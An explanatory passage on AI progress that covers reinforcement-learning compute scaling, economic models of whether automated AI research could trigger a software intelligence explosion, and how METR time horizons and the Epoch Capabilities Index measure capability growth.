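Developers may also have moved compute into reinforcement learning, the reward-based training behind reasoning models. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek used only 3.75% as much compute for this stage of R1-Zero as for pre-training, and that OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. A developer that started at 3.75% and increased its reinforcement-learning compute tenfold would raise its total training compute by only about a third. Methods that work better at scale could therefore have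 produced large gains in 2025 while total compute grew slowly. This can't continue for long, because reinforcement learning soon becomes a large part of the total.

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 hours of chip time comparing methods of reinforcement learning. They found that the share of problems a model solves, R, follows an S-curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the share it solves at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which it has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Solving for C gives the compute needed to reach a given score:

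C = C_mid · ((R − R₀)/(A − R))^(1/B)

The compute needed to reach a score R grows without limit as R approaches the ceiling A. If a new method has a higher ceiling than an old one, the old method cannot reach some scores with any amount of compute, so the compute-efficiency gain at those scores has no finite value. For example, using more precise numbers to calculate the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The efficiency gain from this change is finite at a score of 0.50, but the model cannot reach 0.55 without it.

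Other changes had little effect on the ceiling but helped the model approach it sooner. One reduced the time chips sat idle. Some methods that did better at low compute did worse at high compute, so a developer who chose between them using a small test would pick the wrong one.

The ceilings are extrapolations too, though much shorter ones. In their largest test, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of chip time and correctly predicted the next 50,000. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that such predictions are reliable in mathematics up to about twice the compute used to fit the curve, and less reliable in coding and planning. It also notes that the plateau usually appears only late in training, after far more compute than most researchers can afford. Each ceiling applies to one model and one set of training problems, and larger models had higher ceilings.

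Reinforcement learning may be a scale-dependent improvement. A model has to solve some problems by itself before there is any success to reward, and Forethought notes that small models level off at much lower performance than large ones. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* makes the related point that the technique began to work partly because pre-trained models had become good enough to earn some reward. That improvement in pre-trained models could be due to larger models, better data or both. Nobody has measured how the gain from reinforcement learning changes with compute the way Gundlach and colleagues did for pre-training.

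### If compute stops growing

Scale dependence casts doubt on the common forecasting assumption that software is a separate factor that would keep improving if money, power or chips ran short. If budgets stopped growing and compute rose only 1.5-fold a year through better hardware, the Transformer's gain over the LSTM would rise by 17% a year instead of 71%, and with constant compute it would not rise at all. Any further software progress would have to come from new methods or better data.

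Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for a developer limited to 10¹⁶ FLOP, software might have become only 20 times as efficient over the period they studied, less than the 32-fold gain from a decade of Moore's law. Forethought used figures from an earlier version of the study to make a similar calculation for 2017 to 2025. It found that efficiency doubled about every 7 months when compute grew as it actually did, but only about every 13 months when compute was held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer, which developers can do only once.

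By the same logic, large developers gain more than small ones from the same published method. If one developer has a thousand times as much compute as another, switching from LSTMs to Transformers gives it about 15 times the efficiency gain that the smaller developer gets, in addition to its existing advantage in compute.

A limit on compute could also make new methods harder to find, because researchers need large experiments to tell which ideas are worth keeping. An improvement that matters at 10²⁵ FLOP may look useless in a small experiment. Ho also cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale.

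Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, found that past innovations needed less compute than this suggests. He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute the original researchers had used for each. About half needed no more compute than training GPT-2 did, or no more than eight Nvidia H100 chips. A quarter needed almost no training runs, because they were faster ways to do the same calculations. Barnett concluded that limits on compute alone were unlikely to slow software progress dramatically.

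He counts a minor adjustment and the Transformer as one innovation each. He also leaves out failed experiments and the later work of testing an idea at scale. Among the innovations that needed training runs, the compute used grew about 2.5-fold a year, so the older half of the list may be a poor guide to how much compute researchers need now.

Barnett's result is compatible with scale dependence, because inventing a method and benefiting from it can take very different amounts of compute. He estimates that the experiments in the original Transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total. A developer limited to that much compute could have invented the Transformer, but would have seen only a fraction of the gain it brought to models trained with hundreds of times as much.

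Forethought points out that scale dependence could also make progress at constant compute faster than the past suggests. If each level of compute makes a new set of methods worthwhile, researchers might still have many unexplored ideas if compute stopped growing at a very high level, because those ideas were useless at lower levels. Past rates of progress at 10¹⁸ FLOP would be a poor guide to how many ideas remain at 10²⁷. This is possible, but it assumes that useful methods exist at scales nobody has explored, and so far the evidence for large scale-dependent gains in pre-training comes mostly from two changes.

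A stall in compute growth might also take time to slow AI progress. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) expected compute growth to slow by around 2029 and guessed that AI progress would slow perhaps two or three years later.

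## Diminishing returns to research, and when AI doing AI research could outrun them

If compute stopped growing, software progress would depend mainly on research, and AI systems now do a growing share of that research. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual task could design better machines, which could design better ones still. He called this an intelligence explosion. In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress would keep accelerating on its own while compute and the number of human researchers stayed fixed. Whether this could happen depends on two opposing effects. Better software lets a developer run more AI researchers on the same chips, but each improvement takes more research to find than the last.

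### An equation for research

Most economists who study the question start from a formula that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is software efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. R is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that sets the units.

The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling them multiplies the rate by only 1.41, because some repeat each other's experiments or wait for each other's results.

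The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ · R^λ / A^β. If β is 1 and research effort stays constant, this rate halves every time efficiency doubles. To keep the growth rate constant, R^λ has to rise as fast as A^β.

The returns to research, r, are λ/β. In steady growth, r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. For example, if research effort doubles every 12 months and efficiency doubles every 10 months, r is 1.2. With human researchers, efficiency keeps growing at that pace only as long as companies keep doubling their staff.

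### When AI supplies the researchers

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A. The equation becomes

dA/dt = c · A^(1+λ−β)

where c is a constant. The percentage growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If λ is 1, this is 2^(1/r−1). The table assumes a first doubling of 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace by the 6-fold estimate of Ho and Denain's team.

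| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19× | 21 months | 9.2 years |
| 1 | 1× | 4.5 months | 3.8 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89× | 1.6 months | 2.4 years |
| 2 | 0.71× | 6 days | 1.2 years |

If r is below 1, AI researchers keep improving the software, but more and more slowly. If r is above 1, progress accelerates, though a lower λ weakens the acceleration. With r at 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last if λ is 1, and 0.94 times as long if λ is 0.5.

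With r at 1.2 and λ at 1, infinitely many doublings would fit into about three and a half years, which is a mathematical singularity. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. The formula would stop fitting at some point but could still describe much of the growth before then.

It also assumes that better software speeds up research immediately, but developers have to build an improved system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls this delay the generation time, and shows that efficiency cannot become infinite in finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. Large training runs now take three months or more. Developers could shorten the cycle by repeatedly improving an existing model after pre-training, but nobody knows how far that can go.

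Ord also points out that growth can be faster than exponential without leading to a singularity. If each doubling raises the growth rate by a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, the second doubling takes roughly ½ as long as the first, the third ⅓ as long, the fourth ¼ as long, and so on. The sum of these times has no limit. The usual formula cannot produce this pattern because it makes the growth rate a power of A.

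### What the estimates of r rest on

Researchers estimate r by comparing past growth in efficiency with past growth in research effort. In 2024 Ege Erdil and colleagues did this for computer chess. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought did it for computer vision, and Daniel Eth and Davidson compared doubling times in several areas of software with the growth in research inputs. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made separate estimates for language models and computer vision the same year, measuring research effort by the number of people who had published papers in each field. Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects these estimates and adds one based on staff numbers at AI companies.

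| Estimate | Data | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | – | 1–4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | AI efficiency and company staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

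Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges also include values below 1, where progress would slow down.

The case for a dramatic acceleration relies on the higher estimates. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, averaged Ho and Whitfill's results for three fields and got a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With those values, each doubling would take 76% as long as the last. Within about 17 months of full automation, progress would become ten times as fast, so a year of progress at today's pace would take five weeks.

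This calculation depends on an unusually high λ of 1.40, which means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast. Most models assume that crowding makes λ at most 1. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, each doubling takes 82% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. That would still be extremely fast, so the larger uncertainty is whether r is above 1.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that past growth in compute probably biases r upward, because improvements that depend on scale would have brought smaller gains had compute stayed fixed. Most estimates also leave out progress in post-training and in the tools that models use, which biases r downward. Counting authors could bias r either way, because a narrow definition of a field leaves out researchers elsewhere whose ideas helped, while a broad one includes people who contributed nothing.

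It is also unclear which kind of efficiency A should measure. How many AI researchers a company can run depends on the compute needed to run a finished model, but most estimates of r are based on the compute needed to train one. More efficient training produces a more capable model, and nobody has established how many ordinary researchers one better researcher is worth.

### Separate conditions for efficiency and capability

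The formula treats a large number of weak researchers as equal to a smaller number of strong ones. Tadepalli objects that, by this logic, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore divides research into tasks and distinguishes capability, the share of tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research that a unit of compute produces on those tasks.

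High efficiency is not enough if people still have to do some of the tasks. In Tadepalli's model, total research can never exceed

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

L is the number of human researchers, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how well extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. If σ is zero, extra work elsewhere does not help. AI that does 90% of the tasks can then increase research at most tenfold, because human researchers can only move their effort to the remaining 10%. If σ is 0.61, Tadepalli's central value, the limit is about 370-fold.

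Greater capability alone is not enough either. If AI learns to do more tasks but becomes no cheaper to run, the company has to spread the same number of AI researchers over more work. A software intelligence explosion therefore requires returns above 1 on both efficiency and capability.

Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithm of the first by the logarithm of the second gives returns to efficiency of 1.07. He bases his estimate for capability on the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. He attributes 46% of the time horizon's growth to software. He uses the lengths of 96 tasks that people had completed under timed conditions to calculate that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that only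 people could do before. This gives returns to capability of 3.45.

The capability estimate is much further above 1, but it is sensitive to the choice of tasks and to σ. The 60% figure comes from the 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Including all tasks longer than one hour lowers that figure to about 30% and the returns to about 1.4. If σ is also zero, the returns fall to about 0.5.

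To account for such uncertainties, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, each with different values for the six inputs. Both conditions held in 49% of them, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%.

He says 49% is not the probability of a software intelligence explosion. He chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence, which is too noisy and too focused on the past to support a precise probability. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which makes an explosion look more likely than it should. It leaves out full automation too, as well as the possibility that AI becomes better than any human at choosing research directions, and this last omission makes an explosion look less likely than it should.

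The result depends most on how fast efficiency improves. Both conditions held in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Tadepalli's central rate gives half the weight to the cost of answering graduate-level science questions, which fell about 3.2-fold a year after subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware. That rate alone would put the returns at about 1.4. Gundlach and colleagues found only a 2.6-fold gain over eleven years for methods that work equally well at any scale, which would put the returns at only 0.1. This low figure leaves out data and post-training, but it shows how much the case for an explosion could weaken if training compute stopped growing.

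The returns also depend on what counts as research effort. Tadepalli's estimate of efficiency returns falls from 1.07 to 0.8 if effort includes the compute used for experiments, which has grown faster than staff.

### Whether experiments would run short of compute

AI systems that do research need chips to test their ideas as well as to think of them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If an informative experiment needs 1% as much compute as a final training run, a company with that split can run 900 experiments for every final run, whether it has a thousand researchers or a million.

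More efficient software does not necessarily remove this limit. It makes each experiment more productive, but it also makes the final model more advanced, so researchers may need equally large experiments to learn what works at the new level. They would then be able to run no more useful experiments than before.

In 2025, Whitfill and Wu used changes in the relative cost of researchers and compute to try to measure how well researchers can replace compute. Economists call this measure the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of zero, research needs labour and compute in fixed proportions, so extra researchers add nothing without extra compute. Above 1, extra researchers can make up for much of a shortage of compute.

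Their result depended on how they defined compute. The elasticity was 2.58 when they counted all research compute, but −0.10, within the margin of error of zero, when they counted experiments at the scale of the largest models. Suppose labour and compute start out equally important, and AI then multiplies labour by 1,000 while compute stays fixed. An elasticity of 2.58 would make research about 330 times as productive, while an elasticity of zero would leave it unchanged. The data are therefore consistent with either an explosion or no acceleration.

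Chan and colleagues reply that researchers already use scaling laws to predict the results of large training runs from small ones, and that AI might improve these predictions. In some tests, AI systems have predicted more accurately than human experts which research ideas would succeed, so they could waste fewer experiments. Barnett found that a quarter of past innovations needed almost no training runs, which also supports this reply, although small experiments can miss improvements that depend on scale.

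Training data could also run short. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can instead generate their own solutions and learn from automatic checks. Programs can also check many results in AI research, such as the speed of a calculation. In fields like biology, checking an answer may take a slow and expensive laboratory experiment.

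### Dividing the work among millions of AI researchers

Even with enough compute, some parts of AI research may be much harder to automate than others. Benjamin Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that AI's effect on any field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow overall progress.

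Cunningham and colleagues show how such a bottleneck could turn an apparent explosion into a short spurt. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the compute for that process to zero, training still needs half as much compute as before. Other improvements, such as higher utilisation, have a natural limit.

A model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty compares AI research to picking apples. In it, an AI agent (a program that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision) can pick every apple up to a certain height but none above it. Running more copies of the same agent therefore soon brings little extra benefit, though better AI models would reach higher. According to *Does AI speed up research?*, an article on the economics of AI, agents in March 2026 could find improvements to leading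 algorithms worth about a week of professional work.

In Tadepalli's model, progress can accelerate even though AI never does all the research, as long as the share left to people shrinks fast enough. Davidson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2026 for a model that includes both software and hardware research. Neither result shows which tasks will be hard to automate, and researchers have little data on that.

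There could also be more AI systems doing research than can usefully work at the same time. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person a working day. AI companies now employ thousands of researchers. If AI reached expert level and needed no more computing power to run than today's models, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million.

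Phil Trammell argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that the usual formula greatly exaggerates what such a workforce could do. If λ is constant, every doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same percentage, however many there already are. But in Trammell's example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of finding, building and testing improvements. Many steps in AI training also have to wait for earlier ones. Extra chips let researchers run more experiments at once, but don't make a single long experiment finish much sooner.

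A million AI researchers would also have to share results and avoid repeating each other's work. Trammell uses the term "parallelisation technology" for the tools and methods for dividing and combining research, and says that how fast it improves helps determine whether an explosion occurs. If it keeps up with the number of AI researchers, the standard formula holds. If it improves more slowly than that number but faster than the software itself, progress still accelerates, but less sharply. If it improves only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

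Trammell still expects automated research to produce an explosion eventually, despite the difficulty of coordinating many researchers. Copies of an AI model start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment records instantly, so switching from human to AI researchers could bring a large one-time improvement in coordination. Individual models could also become more intelligent, which would reduce the need for large numbers of them. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when adding more agents stops helping.

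### The sceptics' case

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in his 2017 essay "The implausibility of intelligence explosion" that science already improves itself, because discoveries lead to better instruments and computers, which help scientists make further discoveries. Yet he saw only linear progress, even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially. In his view, physics advanced no more between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950. He blamed harder problems, the difficulty of coordinating more people, and the longer education each new generation needs. He also argued that intelligence depends on a person's body, tools and culture, so improving the brain alone would achieve less than people expect.

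Chollet's history of physics is hard to test because there is no good unit for measuring progress in physics. Where progress can be measured, as with chip density or the compute needed to reach a given test score, it has often been exponential. Physics may also be a poor comparison because better AI software would directly create more AI researchers, while a discovery in physics does not create more physicists.

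Human history is a closer comparison. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found in 1993 that the growth rate of the world's population had risen roughly in proportion to its size over most of the past million years. Kremer's explanation was that more people had more ideas, and better technology fed more people. Population growth has since slowed as families in richer countries have had fewer children. The loop accelerated growth for a long time, but it stopped when better technology no longer led to more people.

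In "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argued that people who predict sustained acceleration have not given enough evidence for such an extraordinary claim. He expected diminishing returns to research, slow steps in the research process, and physical limits on computing to limit acceleration. He also pointed to tasks such as chess, where exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance.

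Moore's law shows that r can be far above 1 even when ideas get harder to find. By Bloom and colleagues' figures, the research workforce grew by about 14% with each doubling of chip density. Density therefore doubled about five times for each doubling in the number of researchers, which makes r about 5. It would be risky to expect the same in software, since chip research also needed increasingly expensive equipment.

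Thorstad is right that acceleration cannot last forever, and Chan and colleagues agree that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches its limits. But even a temporary acceleration could matter a great deal. If r were 1.2 for ten doublings and then fell to 0.8, efficiency would already have grown about a thousandfold in under two and a half years.

The chess example is harder to interpret because a linear rise in test scores can still produce accelerating research if each extra point makes research a fixed percentage more productive. Whether AI research accelerates depends on how large that percentage is.

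### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate it using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks on one scale. They estimate that doubling software efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. They assume that r is 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. For the feedback to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must therefore at least double research effort, which requires an increase of about 15% for each point.

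They compared this threshold with Anthropic's experience. Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 alongside Anthropic's first coding agent. Studies at that time found no clear benefit from AI in engineering work, and one well-known experiment found that it slowed experienced programmers. In 2026, Anthropic staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so by this estimate the feedback is a little over half as strong as the threshold requires.

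Cunningham and colleagues think the true figure is probably lower still. They say the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, since people often overestimate how much AI helps them. Making staff four times as productive would also increase total research less than fourfold, because research needs compute too. In a 2026 survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4-fold to 2-fold.

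The threshold is also uncertain because it is based on software efficiency growing 3-fold a year. If the rate were 10-fold, as Ho guessed for Epoch AI, and research inputs still tripled, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point. A gain of 9% would then be enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. If much of the past progress depended on growing compute, the threshold would be higher than 15%. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the feedback cannot yet sustain itself. The average since early 2025 may also understate the effect of the newest models.

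The companies report that AI is doing much more of the work. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Anthropic also reports that AI did about 1% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision early in 2026, and 26% in August. It estimated these shares by dividing the work into 378 categories, weighting them by staff time, and using its own models to rate how far AI had automated each one. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

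None of these figures directly measures the pace of AI progress. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code does not necessarily mean better models. Even if a company automates most of its routine work, the hardest tasks can still determine how fast it progresses. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, fails some research debugging problems that experienced people solve in hours or days.

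There is some evidence that AI is also improving at judgement calls. In an Anthropic comparison from April 2026, its model Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions about AI research than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the company's 2025 models. Better judgement matters more to the feedback loop than the volume of code does, because choosing good experiments is the main way to do more research with the same compute.

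Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, agree that productivity gains are not yet large enough for an intelligence explosion, but think that newer systems are probably getting close. Forecasters were more doubtful when METR surveyed them in August 2025, before most of this automation. The median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (a forecaster with an exceptional track record) gave 8%.

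Money provides a slower form of feedback. Better AI earns more revenue and attracts more investors, and companies spend the money on chips and data. This could accelerate progress even if r is below 1, but new chip factories and data centres take years to build. Cunningham and colleagues also note that this feedback could stop if AI does not raise economic output fast enough to pay for the growing investment.

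Even if AI research accelerates, AI might not improve quickly at everything. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broader abilities that matter to the economy. AI could improve rapidly at programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but much more slowly at work that depends on experience of the physical world.

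## Whether measured AI capabilities grow exponentially

Measured AI capabilities grow exponentially on some scales and linearly on others, and both can describe the same progress. Moore could count the components on a chip, so everyone agreed on what a doubling was. Capability can't be counted that way, so researchers have to choose a scale for it, such as a rating, a test score or the length of a task. The shape of the curve depends heavily on their choice.

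### Chess ratings and the odds of winning

On the Elo scale used in chess, a player rated 100 points above an opponent should win 64% of the time. In another post for Princeton CITP, Felten plotted the Elo ratings of chess programs since the 1980s. Like Thorstad, he saw only linear gains from exponentially growing inputs, and he thought the same might be true of designing better AI. If a machine's intelligence grows at a rate proportional to the logarithm of that intelligence, its growth over time T is roughly proportional to T log T, which is barely faster than linear.

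The same ratings also imply an exponential. The Elo formula converts a lead of d points into odds of winning:

odds = 10^(d/400)

A lead of 100 Elo points gives a player odds of 1.78 to 1, or a 64% chance of winning, ignoring draws. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) found that chess programs gained an average of 37.6 points a year between 1957 and 2019. At that pace, their odds against an opponent of constant strength rise by 24% a year and double about every three years.

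Measuring in Elo points is no more correct than measuring in odds, but the zero of the Elo scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change any predictions, so a percentage increase in Elo is meaningless. Odds have a true zero and can grow exponentially.

### What ten times the computing power buys

Thompson and his co-authors compared performance with computing power in chess and four other fields.

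| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation in performance that computing power explains |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Weather, three days ahead | temperature error 0.33 °F smaller | 94% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

In each field, each equal gain in performance required multiplying computing power by the same factor. The American weather service increased its computing power nearly a trillion-fold between 1956 and 2017. The error in its three-day forecasts fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017.

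The evidence is much better for some fields than for others. The protein result uses only five data points. The oil result covers one company and adjusts for a trend towards harder wells. The percentages attributed to computing power also include gains from the new algorithms that developers needed to use it.

Thompson and colleagues conclude that linear gains in performance require exponentially more computing power. However, they also fitted a power law, in which performance is proportional to computing power raised to a small exponent, and it fits about as well. It explains 92% of the variation in weather forecasts and 63% in Go. Under a power law, exponential growth in computing power produces exponential growth in performance, but at a much lower rate. With their chess exponent of 0.05 and computing power growing 38% a year, performance grows 1.6% a year, which is hard to distinguish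 from linear growth.

### How METR builds a time horizon

METR's time horizon measures AI in minutes of human work, a unit with a true zero. METR has a suite of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which a program can mark automatically. It pays skilled people to do the tasks as fast as they can and averages the successful times. If it has no usable times for a task, an expert estimates the length. An AI agent then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

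p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. Solving for p = 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, h · (1/4)^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the 50% horizon is 11 hours 59 minutes and the 80% horizon is a little over an hour.

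A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an AI can work alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The human times are for a newcomer to the project, such as a freelance contractor. Each task must be a single piece of work, so solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

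| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | – |

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. A simple model shows how reliability could produce an exponential. Suppose an agent has a constant chance λ of making a fatal mistake for each minute of work the task would take a human. Its chance of finishing a task of length t is e^(−λt), and its 50% horizon is (ln 2)/λ. Halving the error rate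 doubles the horizon, so cutting the error rate by a fixed percentage each year makes the horizon grow exponentially. In this model the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, but for Opus 4.6 it is about a tenth, so real failures are less regular than the model assumes.

### Seven months, four months or three

The doubling time depends on where the trend starts. METR (2026) published the first three figures below in January, and Poleg took the other two from METR's results file, which has data up to April 2026.

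| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to late 2025 | 196 days | 3.6× |
| 2023 to late 2025 | 131 days | 6.9× |
| 2024 to late 2025 | 89 days | 17× |
| All models to April 2026 | 188 days | 3.8× |
| 2023 to April 2026 | 129 days | 7.1× |

The choice of tasks also affects the measured growth rate. In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Older models did worse on the new suite, with the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 falling by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Some of the apparent speed-up therefore came from changing the test.

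METR found that an exponential fitted the results for models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that becomes infinite at a fixed date. If the doubling time has fallen from seven months to about four, either the pace changed once, around 2024, or the doubling time keeps shrinking. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on LessWrong, favours a single, temporary change. It predicts that the seven-month pace will return in 2026 or 2027, once companies can no longer expand reinforcement learning so quickly.

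### Why horizons above 16 hours are unreliable

In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its fitting program, which had made all the fitted curves too shallow by penalising steep ones. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The first five rows of the table of models predate the correction, but the figure for Opus 4.6 includes it.

METR also analysed the data in other reasonable ways, which changed Opus 4.6's result a great deal because that model was closest to the limits of the suite.

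| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Both changes | 5 h 20 min |

When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Better performance lowered the estimate because the model's occasional failures on these easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, which moved its 50% point to longer tasks.

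The suite has few long tasks to correct such distortions. Only 31 tasks take people eight hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR had timed people on only five of those 31. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The doubling time is less sensitive to errors in the human times than any single horizon is. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to include uncertainty about the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could more than double or halve the horizons. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time. But the doubling time could be wrong if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler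 did not have the data to check this.

Over short periods, the trend is hard to see. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously better.

### A straight line that is also an exponential

The Epoch Capabilities Index does not use human times. The method comes from Ho and colleagues, who assumed that a model's score on a benchmark depends on two numbers:

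score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when C equals D. Fitting all the scores together lets researchers compare two models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks.

The capability of the best models rose in a roughly straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), even though the formula contains no dates. The scale's zero is arbitrary, as with Elo. Ho and colleagues set it at the difficulty of one benchmark, and Epoch AI uses a different scale for its published index. Percentage growth in the index is therefore meaningless, and the index cannot double in the way that transistor counts do.

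Ho and colleagues then compared their scale with METR's and found a close match:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The formula gives a time horizon of 3.8 minutes for GPT-4, which has a C of 1.60, and three hours for GPT-5, which has a C of 2.65. Both are close to METR's figures. Under this formula, linear growth in C and exponential growth in the time horizon describe the same progress. Adding 0.55 units to C each year multiplies the time horizon by 7.6, so it doubles about every four months.

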